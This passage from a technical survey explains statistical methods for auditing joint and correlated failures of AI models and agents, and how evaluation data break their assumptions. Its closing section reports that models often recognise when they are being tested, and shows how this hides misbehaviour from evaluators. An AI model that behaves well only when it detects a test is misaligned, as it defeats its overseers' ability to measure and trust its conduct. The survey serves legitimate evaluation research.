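1. As before, treat the probabilities of the 2ᵐ patterns as unknowns.
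2. For each subset tested, count the tasks on which all its members succeeded, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate.
3. Divide the permitted error among the intervals, so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. With ten intervals, each may be wrong 0.5% of the time.
4. Find the lowest all-success rate of any joint distribution that is consistent with every interval.

This lowest rate is a lower bound on the true all-success rate whenever the intervals contain the true subset rates, because the true joint distribution is then among the candidates. The bound holds however the components depend on one another. An auditor can get an upper bound on the all-fail rate by counting failures instead of successes and finding the highest all-fail rate among the candidates.

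Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the program to their 717 tasks, first with only single and pairwise rates, then with triples added. The last row below shows the direct count for comparison.

| Rates used | Possible all-success rates if the measured rates were exact | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Singles, pairs and triples (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |
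| All four together | 0.533 | about 0.50 |

Adding triples raises the floor by almost 17 percentage points without any new tasks, mostly by limiting the effect of sampling error. With pairs alone, the program can combine the least favourable values in ten intervals, and these small errors add up to a much lower floor. A narrower identified set accounts for little of the gain, since its lower end rises only from 0.508 to 0.527.

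Adding more rates can also lower the floor, because each interval gets a smaller share of the permitted error and so becomes wider. An auditor can avoid this by dividing the error in advance among all the rates they might use. In the example with pairs only, this precaution lowers the floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

The program is practical only for small sets, so an auditor of a long chain of agents would have to certify smaller groups and combine the results, which gives a looser bound. All the subset tests must also use the same mix of tasks. If one team tests a pair on easy tasks and another tests a different pair on hard ones, their results do not describe a single joint distribution.

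### Fitted copulas and larger samples

An auditor can also fit a copula to the single and pairwise rates and use it to calculate the joint rate. In the earlier three-component example, a Gaussian copula gave an all-success rate of 0.392, while another distribution with the same single and pairwise rates had an all-success rate of 0.330.

An analyst gets a floor from the copula by subtracting a margin for sampling error from its estimate. This margin is usually found with the *bootstrap*, which refits the copula to many random resamples of the data and measures how much the estimate varies. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of tasks n grows, but the copula's error of 0.062 stays the same. The margin may happen to be large enough to cover that error in a small study, but in a large one the floor settles just below 0.392, which is above the true rate.

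Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever the fitted model overstates the true rate, the floor's *coverage* tends to zero. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the floor lies at or below the true rate, and here it should be 95%. They also simulated 200 studies at each of four sample sizes:

| Tasks per study | Copula floor, when the copula is wrong | Copula floor, when the copula is right | Linear program floor, either case |
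|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% | 100% |

An earlier version of the preprint reported a collapse in data simulated from the Gaussian copula itself. The copula is correct for such data, so no collapse should occur, and the current version corrects the mistake.

The simulation shows how wrong a copula's estimate can be, but not how often this happens with real systems, because the researchers chose the worst distribution compatible with the pairwise rates. A copula can also err in the safe direction by giving a floor that is too low. Running all three components together on 2,000 tasks would reveal the problem, since the gap between 0.392 and 0.330 is more than five standard errors at that sample size. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend using the copula's estimate only as a diagnostic. If it is far above the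 linear program's floor, measuring larger subsets may be worthwhile.

### Testing a model's fit with one- and two-way tables

One possible solution is to test how well the copula fits the data. Psychometricians, who study exams and questionnaires, have developed such tests for similar data, in which many people answer the same set of questions. In an audit, inputs take the place of people and models take the place of questions.

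The classic chi-squared test compares the observed and expected number of people with each pattern of answers. But an exam with 20 right-or-wrong questions has about a million possible patterns, and most never occur in a sample of ordinary size, which makes the test's p-values unreliable. Alberto Maydeu-Olivares and Harry Joe addressed this problem in 2005 and 2006 papers with statistics that use only small tables of counts.

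The best known of these, M₂, uses the share of people who answer each question correctly and the share who answer both questions in each pair correctly. For 20 questions, that is 210 numbers instead of one for each of the roughly one million possible patterns of right and wrong answers. M₂ measures how far the observed numbers are from the model's predictions, taking into account their sampling errors and the correlations between those errors. If the model is correct, M₂ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution.

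Even a few hundred people provide enough data for these small tables, so the p-values are much more reliable. M₂ is also often better at detecting errors in pairs, because it doesn't spread the evidence over a million patterns. But it can miss errors that appear only in triples or larger groups. In the three-component example, a copula fitted to the single and pairwise rates reproduces them exactly, so M₂ would miss the error. A related statistic, M₃, adds triples and could detect the error, but it needs 1,350 numbers for 20 questions.

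### Testing for joint independence

Other tests use the full pattern of results to check whether outputs are mutually independent. One measure of how far they are from independence is *total correlation*, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960. It is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole set:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(X_m) − H(X₁, …, X_m)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Total correlation is the sum of the outputs' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero exactly when the outputs are mutually independent. In the earlier example with three yes/no outputs, each output has one bit of entropy, for a sum of three bits. The joint entropy is two bits, because four patterns are equally likely. The total correlation is one bit, even though every pair is independent.

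Total correlation is difficult to estimate for large sets of outputs. The simplest method uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities, and it tends to overstate dependence because many patterns never appear in the sample. For ten independent fair coins observed 1,000 times, the estimate averages about 0.8 bits, although the true value is zero. That error is nearly as large as the true total correlation of ten outputs that follow a parity rule, which is one bit. An auditor therefore needs to know what estimate independent outputs would produce.

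*Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a test based on a statistic called dHSIC, which measures the distance between the actual joint distribution of the outputs and the one they would have if they were independent. dHSIC uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two outputs are, so it can handle numbers and text as well as pass/fail results.

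For pass/fail results, the simplest kernel scores 1 when two results match and 0 when they differ. With this kernel, dHSIC is a sum over all patterns:

dHSIC = Σ (actual probability of the pattern − probability under independence)²

In the three-output example, each of the eight patterns has probability 1/4 or 0, compared with 1/8 under independence. Each squared difference is 1/64, so dHSIC, the sum of all eight, is 1/8. dHSIC is zero for any two of the outputs.

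In real data dHSIC is rarely zero even when the outputs are independent, so the test needs a benchmark:

1. Put the results in a table with one row for each input and one column for each output.
2. Calculate dHSIC for this table.
3. Shuffle each column separately. This keeps every output's failure rate the same but breaks any connection between outputs.
4. Recalculate dHSIC, and repeat the shuffling many times.
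5. Reject independence if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

If the outputs are independent, each shuffled table is as likely as the original, so the test raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time, even in small samples. Pfister and colleagues did not prove that the test is consistent, meaning that it would detect every kind of dependence given enough data. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) addresses this gap. Pfister and colleagues did prove consistency for a bootstrap version, which samples each column with replacement, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. A third version is faster but has neither guarantee.

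A rejection shows only that some dependence exists. AI models that tend to get the same questions wrong will usually fail the test because of their pairwise correlations, so a rejection is not evidence about larger groups. A pass is also weak evidence of safety. If a common shock occurs on 1 input in 100,000, as in the earlier example, a test with 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no shock, in which case no statistic can detect it.

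### Searching every group up to a given size

An auditor could test every group of outputs to find those with unusual joint behaviour. A set of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and more than 41 billion groups of four. Testing every triple at the 5% level would produce about 8.3 million false alarms even if all the outputs were independent.

*Testing k-wise and Almost k-wise Independence* (Alon, Andoni and colleagues, 2007) studies how much data such a search requires. In the paper, a set of yes/no outputs is k-wise independent if any k of them behave like independent fair coins. The test uses the *bias* of a group of outputs, which is the probability that an even number of them are "yes" minus the probability that an odd number are. A set is k-wise independent exactly when every group of up to k outputs has zero bias. In the three-output example, every pair has zero bias,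 but the triple has a bias of 1 because the number of "yes" outputs is always even.

A test for k-wise independence estimates the bias of every group of up to k outputs and passes the set if all the estimates are close to zero. Alon and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to distinguish a k-wise independent set of n outputs from one that is at least a distance δ from every such set. Distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If we ignore constants and some slower-growing factors, about nᵏ/δ² samples are enough, and at least n^((k−1)/2)/δ are necessary. For triples among 1,000 outputs, these bounds are 10⁹/δ² and 1,000/δ, so the number of samples needed remains very uncertain.

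Checking only that each group is approximately independent takes much less data. The number of inputs needed grows with the logarithm of n, because each input provides information about every group. By a standard calculation, estimating a single bias to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 740 inputs. Estimating the biases of all pairs among 1,000 outputs to the same accuracy takes about 3,400, and all triples about 4,500.

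Computing time still grows quickly with the size of the groups. Alon and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm exists for this less demanding test when k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. Their argument depends on an unproven conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

Fair coins are also a poor model of AI failures, which may occur on only 1% of inputs. *Testing Non-uniform k-wise Independent Distributions over Product Spaces* extends the method to outputs whose possible values are not equally likely, but rare events remain hard to detect. An accuracy of 0.1 is too coarse to reveal three models failing together once in 10,000 inputs, and an auditor would need tens of thousands of inputs to see this happen more than a few times.

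### Separating redundancy from synergy

Auditors may also want to know what kind of dependence a group has. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that several source variables carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and *synergistic* information only from several sources together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should describe a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task.

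For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, let R be the redundancy, U₁ and U₂ the unique information and S the synergy. Then

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left-hand sides are mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the three-output example, take A and B as the sources and C as the target. Neither source alone gives any information about C, but together they determine it. If none of the four parts can be negative, the synergy must be one bit and the other three parts must be zero.

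Usually the three equations don't settle the answer, because there are four unknowns. Analysts need a separate rule for redundancy, and one common choice sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). This rule can give odd results, for example when the target is a record of two independent coin tosses and the sources are the tosses themselves. Each source gives one bit and together they give two, so the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, even though the tosses have nothing in common and each fully determines its own half of the record. Riedl and Rosas note that researchers have proposed many other rules, that some of the properties they want are incompatible, and that no rule is best for every purpose.

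Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy among AI agents playing a number-guessing game. One of the tests uses the current moves of two agents as the sources and both of their next moves as the target. If each agent's next move depends only on its own current move, the case resembles the coin example, and the redundancy rule in Riedl's main analysis could give a positive synergy score even though the agents don't interact.

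Riedl therefore compares the scores with those from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle preserves each agent's behaviour over time but breaks the alignment between agents. Two agents that did not interact would score about as high after this shuffle as before, so their score would not count as evidence of coordination.

Riedl also repeats the analysis with the smaller-of-two rule, calling its synergy estimates more conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. For two sources, the equations imply the opposite. Rearranging them gives

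S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + R

so any overstatement of R raises S by the same amount.

Small samples add a further upward bias, as they do for total correlation. To reduce it, Riedl sorts each agent's guesses into only two categories, studies pairs instead of whole groups, and adds half a count to every possible combination so that none has an estimated probability of zero. Because this test uses only pairs, it cannot detect synergy that requires three or more agents. A second test compares how well the group's total error predicts its own future with the sum of how well each agent predicts that future. It can detect synergy in larger groups, but it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, so the score can be negative even when synergy is present.

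The full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable. It has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six. Analysts can instead calculate a summary such as the *O-information*, which is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. But redundancy and synergy can cancel out. Three copies of the same coin toss have an O-information of +1 bit, and three outputs that follow a parity rule have −1 bit. A system made up of these two groups, independent of each other, has an O-information of zero, the same as six independent coin tosses.

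### A test that ignores joint behaviour by design

A test can also miss joint behaviour because of the way it measures similarity. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a test for customers who use a language model through a provider's servers, where the provider might replace the model with a cheaper or modified version without telling them. The test compares the provider's responses with those from a reference copy of the model to check whether both sets come from the same distribution.

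The test checks whether responses within each set are more alike than responses from different sets. The researchers preferred the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two responses to a prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). The average count depends only on how often each token appears at each position (the marginals), so the test cannot detect differences in how tokens combine.

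Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. For both models, each word is "yes" half the time. The distance between them under the Hamming kernel is zero, so collecting more responses would not help a test based on that distance tell them apart. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not distinguish every pair of distributions.

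The researchers accept this limitation because the Hamming test works well with little data. A kernel that counts only identical responses can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical responses. In experiments with an average of ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the Hamming test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Most of these modifications change how often individual tokens appear. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services in summer 2024 and found that the responses of 11 differed from those of the reference model.

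The limitation would matter much more if an auditor used the same kernel to look for coordination. The auditor could treat the actions of 1,000 agents as the positions in one long response and compare the deployment with a reference set of independent agents. If the agents coordinated without changing how often each one took each action, the test would find no difference. Squaring the Hamming kernel would make the test sensitive to differences in how pairs of agents act together, and cubing it would add triples. Higher powers need more data because they depend on larger groups of actions matching at once.

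### When φ and the odds ratio disagree

Even for pairs, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. The phi coefficient depends partly on how often each model fails. An alternative is the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that one model fails when the other has failed with the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded:

odds ratio = (both fail × neither fails) / (only the first fails × only the second fails)

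An odds ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent. Consider two pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 inputs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First model fails | 100 | 100 |
| Second model fails | 100 | 10 |
| Both fail | 50 | 9 |
| φ | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 17 | 89 |

The odds ratio is much higher for pair 2, where the first model fails in nine of the ten cases in which the second fails. But φ is lower for pair 2, where it cannot exceed about 0.30.

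In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that φ and the odds ratio ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. When they paired an agent with a different model from the same vendor, φ was 0.75. With a model from another vendor it was 0.82, which would suggest that changing vendors makes shared failures more common. However, the same-vendor model was weaker and failed on 51% of tasks, compared with 37% for the other. The odds ratio was about 131 for the same-vendor pair and 107 for the cross-vendor pair. The difference between the odds ratios is within sampling error, so the data do not show that either vendor choice is better.

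The researchers disclose that they decided to emphasize the odds ratio only after seeing this reversal. They prefer it because multiplying all the counts in one row or column of a co-failure table by the same number leaves the odds ratio unchanged, which is true for any data. But the odds ratio becomes infinite or undefined if one of the models never fails alone. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each of the four cells, but the result can depend heavily on this correction when failures are rare.

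An operator choosing a backup may care more about how many failures it would catch. In pair 1, the second model also fails on 50 of the first model's 100 failures. In pair 2, the second model fails on only 9 of them, so it is a much better backup despite the higher odds ratio.

### What each tool requires

| Tool | Data needed | What it certifies or estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
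| Clopper–Pearson interval | Whole set run on the same inputs | Bound on the rate of a joint event | Independent inputs, with the number fixed in advance |
| Betting test | Whole set run on a sequence of inputs | Success rate above a threshold, whenever the operator stops | A system below the threshold never exceeds it after any series of results |
| Linear program | Joint success counts for subsets | Bound on the all-success or all-fail rate | Independent inputs and the same mix of tasks for every subset |
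| Fitted copula | Single and pairwise rates | Estimate of any joint rate | The true distribution belongs to the chosen family |
| M₂ | Single and pairwise rates | Evidence that a model fits these rates badly | Independent inputs and a large enough sample |
| Total correlation | Whole set run on the same inputs | Estimate of overall dependence | Enough data to observe most patterns, or a correction for bias |
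| dHSIC with shuffling | Whole set run on the same inputs | Evidence against mutual independence | Independent inputs |
| Test of k-wise independence | Whole set run on many inputs | Evidence of dependence in groups of up to k | Independent inputs, and outputs like fair coins in the basic version |
| Partial information decomposition | Sources and target observed together | Estimates of redundancy and synergy | A suitable rule for redundancy |
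| Equality test with the Hamming kernel | Responses from two systems | Evidence that token frequencies differ | Independent responses to the same mix of prompts |
| φ or odds ratio | Two models run on the same inputs | Strength of association between two models' failures | Independent inputs, and similar failure rates when comparing values of φ |

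## How evaluation data break the tools' assumptions

Most of the tools above assume that test inputs are drawn independently from the mix of inputs the models receive in deployment, and that every output is labelled correctly. Evaluation data often break these assumptions. Some violations only make an estimate look more precise than it is, and an auditor can correct for them by widening the interval. Others bias the estimate, so more data of the same kind only makes the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

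### Prompts in families and repeated answers

Test questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a red-team benchmark may contain many versions of one harmful request. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one. The usual standard error is calculated as if the questions were independent, so it is too small.

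Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists use for the same problem. Write s for the score on one question, s̄ for the average score, n for the number of questions and SE for the usual standard error. Then

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. It is large when the scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, and close to zero when they are uncorrelated. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

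The *design effect* gives a quick version of the correction. It is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results per group and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two results from the same group. The effective number of results is the total number divided by the design effect. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), a single-author company preprint, ran 120 prompts about finding an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker five times on each of four models and recorded whether each answer named a person. That makes 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. With ρ = 0.258, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carry as much information as about 407 independent ones.

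The same correction would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction when comparing the four models. All of them answered every prompt, so an unusual prompt affects them all and its effect largely cancels out when their scores are compared. Żatuchin therefore compared the models by shuffling results within each prompt. Miller likewise recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each question. If the scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

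Averaging a model's scores over repeated answers to the same question reduces the variance from randomness in its answers, but not the variance from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, taking K answers multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3, so a second answer cuts it by a third and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Analysts should average the scores for each question first, then compute the standard error across questions.

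Clustering also makes an unsafe model more likely to pass a test without any failures. Kaur warns against putting an effective number into the exact interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and suggests a *beta-binomial* model instead, in which each family of prompts has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If a model fails on 1% of prompts overall, a test with 300 independent prompts has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the prompts form 12 families of 25 and ρ is 0.1, that chance rises to 23%. Doubling the size of each family reduces it to 12%, while doubling the number of families reduces it to 5%.

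When testers sample several responses to each prompt, a count of harmful prompts does not give the share of harmful responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. Kaur points out that the testers scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted prompts. The count supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but not for the share of responses, which is what users experience. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no description of the dependence between trials.

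### Tests that miss the same flaws

Developers often put a new model through several tests and release it only if it passes them all. If the tests err independently, a flawed model is unlikely to pass many of them. But similar tests may miss the same flaws.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, a preprint, calculates the cost of this dependence. The example has 1,000 flawed candidate models and 10 good ones. A flawed candidate passes any given test 30% of the time, a good one passes 95% of the time, and the developer wants a 99% chance that a released model is good. There are 100 flawed candidates for each good one, and the developer wants 99 good releases for each flawed one, so good candidates must pass the whole suite at least 9,900 times as often as flawed ones. With k independent tests, this requires

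(0.95 / 0.30)ᵏ ≥ 9,900

which takes 8 tests.

To represent dependence, Pollanen uses a Gaussian copula in which a candidate's hidden score on each test is

score = √ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Both θ and ε follow a standard normal distribution. A candidate's θ is the same for all of its tests, while ε is drawn afresh for each test. Good and flawed candidates have different thresholds for passing, set to match the pass rates above. For a flawed candidate, a high θ means the flaw is hard for the whole suite to detect.

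| Latent correlation ρ | Tests needed | Good candidates that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers grow so fast because the early tests remove the flawed candidates that are easy to catch. The flawed candidates that remain mostly have a high θ and pass further tests easily. Every added test also rejects some good candidates.

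These figures are calculated from a model, not measured from any developer's tests. The model assumes that all tests have the same error rates, that a single normally distributed factor connects them, and that ρ is the same for good and flawed candidates. The latent correlation is also higher than φ, the correlation between the pass/fail results. When half of a group passes each test, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of 1/3.

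The Gaussian copula also leaves out common shocks, so in this model a large enough suite can reach any target below 100%. But if 1 flawed candidate in 5,000 passed every test, however many the developer added, at most 98% of releases would be good on average.

Dependence between tests can also help. Pollanen describes two tests on which good candidates always get matching results and flawed candidates always get opposite ones. Either test alone cannot distinguish the groups, since both pass it half the time, but the two results together separate them perfectly.

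Guessing the correlation ρ between tests can lead a developer to release more flawed candidates than expected. In another example, a developer applies 12 tests to 500 candidates, of which 10 are good. If ρ is 0.2, as assumed, 94% of the candidates that pass every test are good. If ρ is actually 0.4, only 62% are, and the expected number of flawed releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. The developer cannot get ρ from leaderboard scores, because differences in overall quality make tests look correlated even if they do not miss the same flaws. The developer has to estimate ρ separately among candidates known to be good and candidates known to be flawed.

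A developer could avoid the normal model by counting how many known flawed candidates pass and using the exact intervals described earlier. But Pollanen calculates that a developer choosing among 20 possible pass marks would need about 221,000 flawed candidates, with none passing, to certify the 99% target, even after establishing that at least 30% of good candidates pass. Checkpoints from one training run are too similar to count as independent candidates.

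### Shared random numbers

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an evaluator gives several models the same random numbers, in practice by using the same random seed. This changes the joint distribution of the models' outputs but leaves each model's own distribution unchanged, so no single-output check can detect it.

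Suppose two identical copies of a model each answer a question correctly half the time. With separate random numbers, they disagree half the time and both fail 25% of the time. With shared random numbers, they always give the same answer, so both fail 50% of the time.

Sharing random numbers makes it easier to compare average scores. If R and R′ are the scores of two models, then

variance of R − R′ with separate numbers = variance with shared numbers + 2 Cov(R, R′)

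where the covariance is the one under shared numbers. When it is positive, the evaluator needs fewer samples. In one comparison between Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples. The saving was up to 75% for very similar models and essentially zero for very different ones.

Win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, can change even with unlimited data. Suppose each question has one preferred answer, which three models give with these probabilities:

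| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Question 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average win rate, separate random numbers | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.162 |
| Average win rate, shared random numbers | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first when the models use separate random numbers, but model 1 ranks first when they share them. With shared numbers, the model with the lower probability of success on a question never wins it, and the other model wins with a probability equal to the difference between the two. In an experiment with 500 chat questions, a Llama model tied for first with a compressed version of itself under separate random numbers, but came first alone under shared ones.

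An auditor who wants to know how often deployed copies of a model fail together has to draw random numbers the way the deployment does. If the copies draw separately in deployment but share a seed in the test, the test will usually overstate how often they fail together.

Removing the randomness causes other problems. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so identical copies give the same answer to the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a single greedy run can miss dangerous low-probability outputs. Miller also advises against reducing randomness just to get a steadier score, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

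Copies that draw separate random numbers can still affect one another through the hardware. Servers process requests in batches, and small rounding differences can make an answer depend on the other requests in its batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of batch composition on refusals, in a test that could detect a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Individual answers did occasionally change, more often becoming less safe than safer. The changes disappeared with software that makes each answer independent of its batch.

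### Joint events missing from the records

To count a joint event, an auditor needs to know what every member of the set did on the same occasion. A session log covers one conversation or one agent's run, which is enough for a single-output check. But when many copies crash a server by all choosing it, each log shows only one ordinary request. Unless the logs share a clock and identify the server in the same way, the auditor cannot reconstruct the event and will count no joint failures, which makes the system look safer than it is.

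Benchmark results lose the same information when developers publish only total scores. In a fictional example by Miller, two models fail on 34.5% and 37.0% of the problems in a maths test. Given only these totals, both models could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 34.5% of the problems. Miller recommends also publishing the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.50 in the example. The share of joint failures must then be about 24%, compared with 13% if the failures were independent. For three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together, so developers would need to publish every model's result on every question. For deployed agents, the equivalent is a record of the time, the input, the model version and any shared resource, in a form that can be matched across sessions.

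### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether an output is a failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for the judge's errors in a single rate. It requires the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it wrongly accepts, which evaluators can estimate from a sample with human labels. The standard correction is

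true accuracy = (observed accuracy − wrongly accepted share) / (correctly accepted share − wrongly accepted share)

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a model that answers correctly 50% of the time will score 60%, and one that answers correctly 90% of the time will score 84%.

This does not correct a joint failure rate, which also depends on whether the judge makes its mistakes on the same inputs across models. Suppose a judge has the wrong reference answer for 1% of questions and marks every model wrong on them. It will report an all-fail rate of at least 1%, even if the models never all fail together. A judge that cannot recognise one kind of failure will make the reported rate too low, because it will miss that failure in every model.

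Asking the same judge again does little to remove its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, each of which judged the same answers ten times under three different prompts. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the intraclass correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand judgments would carry less information than two independent ones.

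Repeated judgments can also mislead analysts about the judge's accuracy. A common method estimates a judge's error rates without human labels, from the number of times the judge accepts each answer. It assumes that judgments of an answer are independent once we know whether the answer is correct, so the counts follow a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. A judge that keeps repeating its verdict accepts most answers either zero or ten times out of ten. Under the binomial model, this consistency implies low error rates. The method underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Zhang and Martinez examined.

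Their correction replaces each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. Each answer has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, and the judgments are independent given that probability. This adds one parameter, the intraclass correlation ρ. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and its judgments are independent, it will accept an incorrect answer ten times in a row about once in ten billion cases. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.8, the same judge does this for 5.5% of incorrect answers.

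On the balanced part of the benchmark, the correction's 95% intervals contained the judge's true rate of wrong acceptances in 90% of cases, while the binomial model's intervals never did. But the correction needs at least five judgments per answer to estimate the correlation ρ reliably, and the judge must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It also leaves a large error when ρ is high. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, it underestimated a true total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.19.

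Where the judge did favour correct answers, having humans label 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled answers to have a representative share of correct ones. The labels did not make the model better at identifying which individual answers were correct, and an auditor needs to know that to tell which failures coincide. Using a panel of different judges does not guarantee that an auditor will know this either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated another judge's wrong answer on 73 of that judge's 84 most confident errors.

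### Tests that differ from deployment

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of inputs the testers used. If all failures occur on inputs the test almost never includes, the failure rate in deployment could be close to 100%. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary requests, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

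A system's tools and settings can also differ without the tester noticing. Żatuchin meant to test models that search the web, but sent the first 600 requests to OpenAI's model through an interface that did not support search for that model. Żatuchin discarded those answers and collected new ones, but 23% of the model's answers still cited no source.

Updates are a particular problem for joint behaviour because they can affect every copy of a model at once, so an error introduced by an update would be a common shock. Results from before and after an update also do not form a single sample. Testers can rerun the evaluation after each change to the model, prompt or tools, but this leaves less data for each version.

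### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may state in its reasoning that it is being tested, or the recognition may show only in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a difference in internal activity between test prompts and deployment prompts in all six models it examined.

Recent measurements suggest that models often recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers compared the behaviour of six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding sessions. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in 5% to 23% of real sessions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test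 awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that the card does not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

This recognition can act as a common cause of every result in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate a when it treats a situation as real and b when it treats it as a test, and let w be the share of test runs that it recognises. The test then measures

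wb + (1 − w)a

If a is 1%, b is zero and w is 84%, the measured rate is 0.16%. A test with 299 runs will then show no failures 62% of the time, compared with 5% if the model recognised none of the runs as tests.

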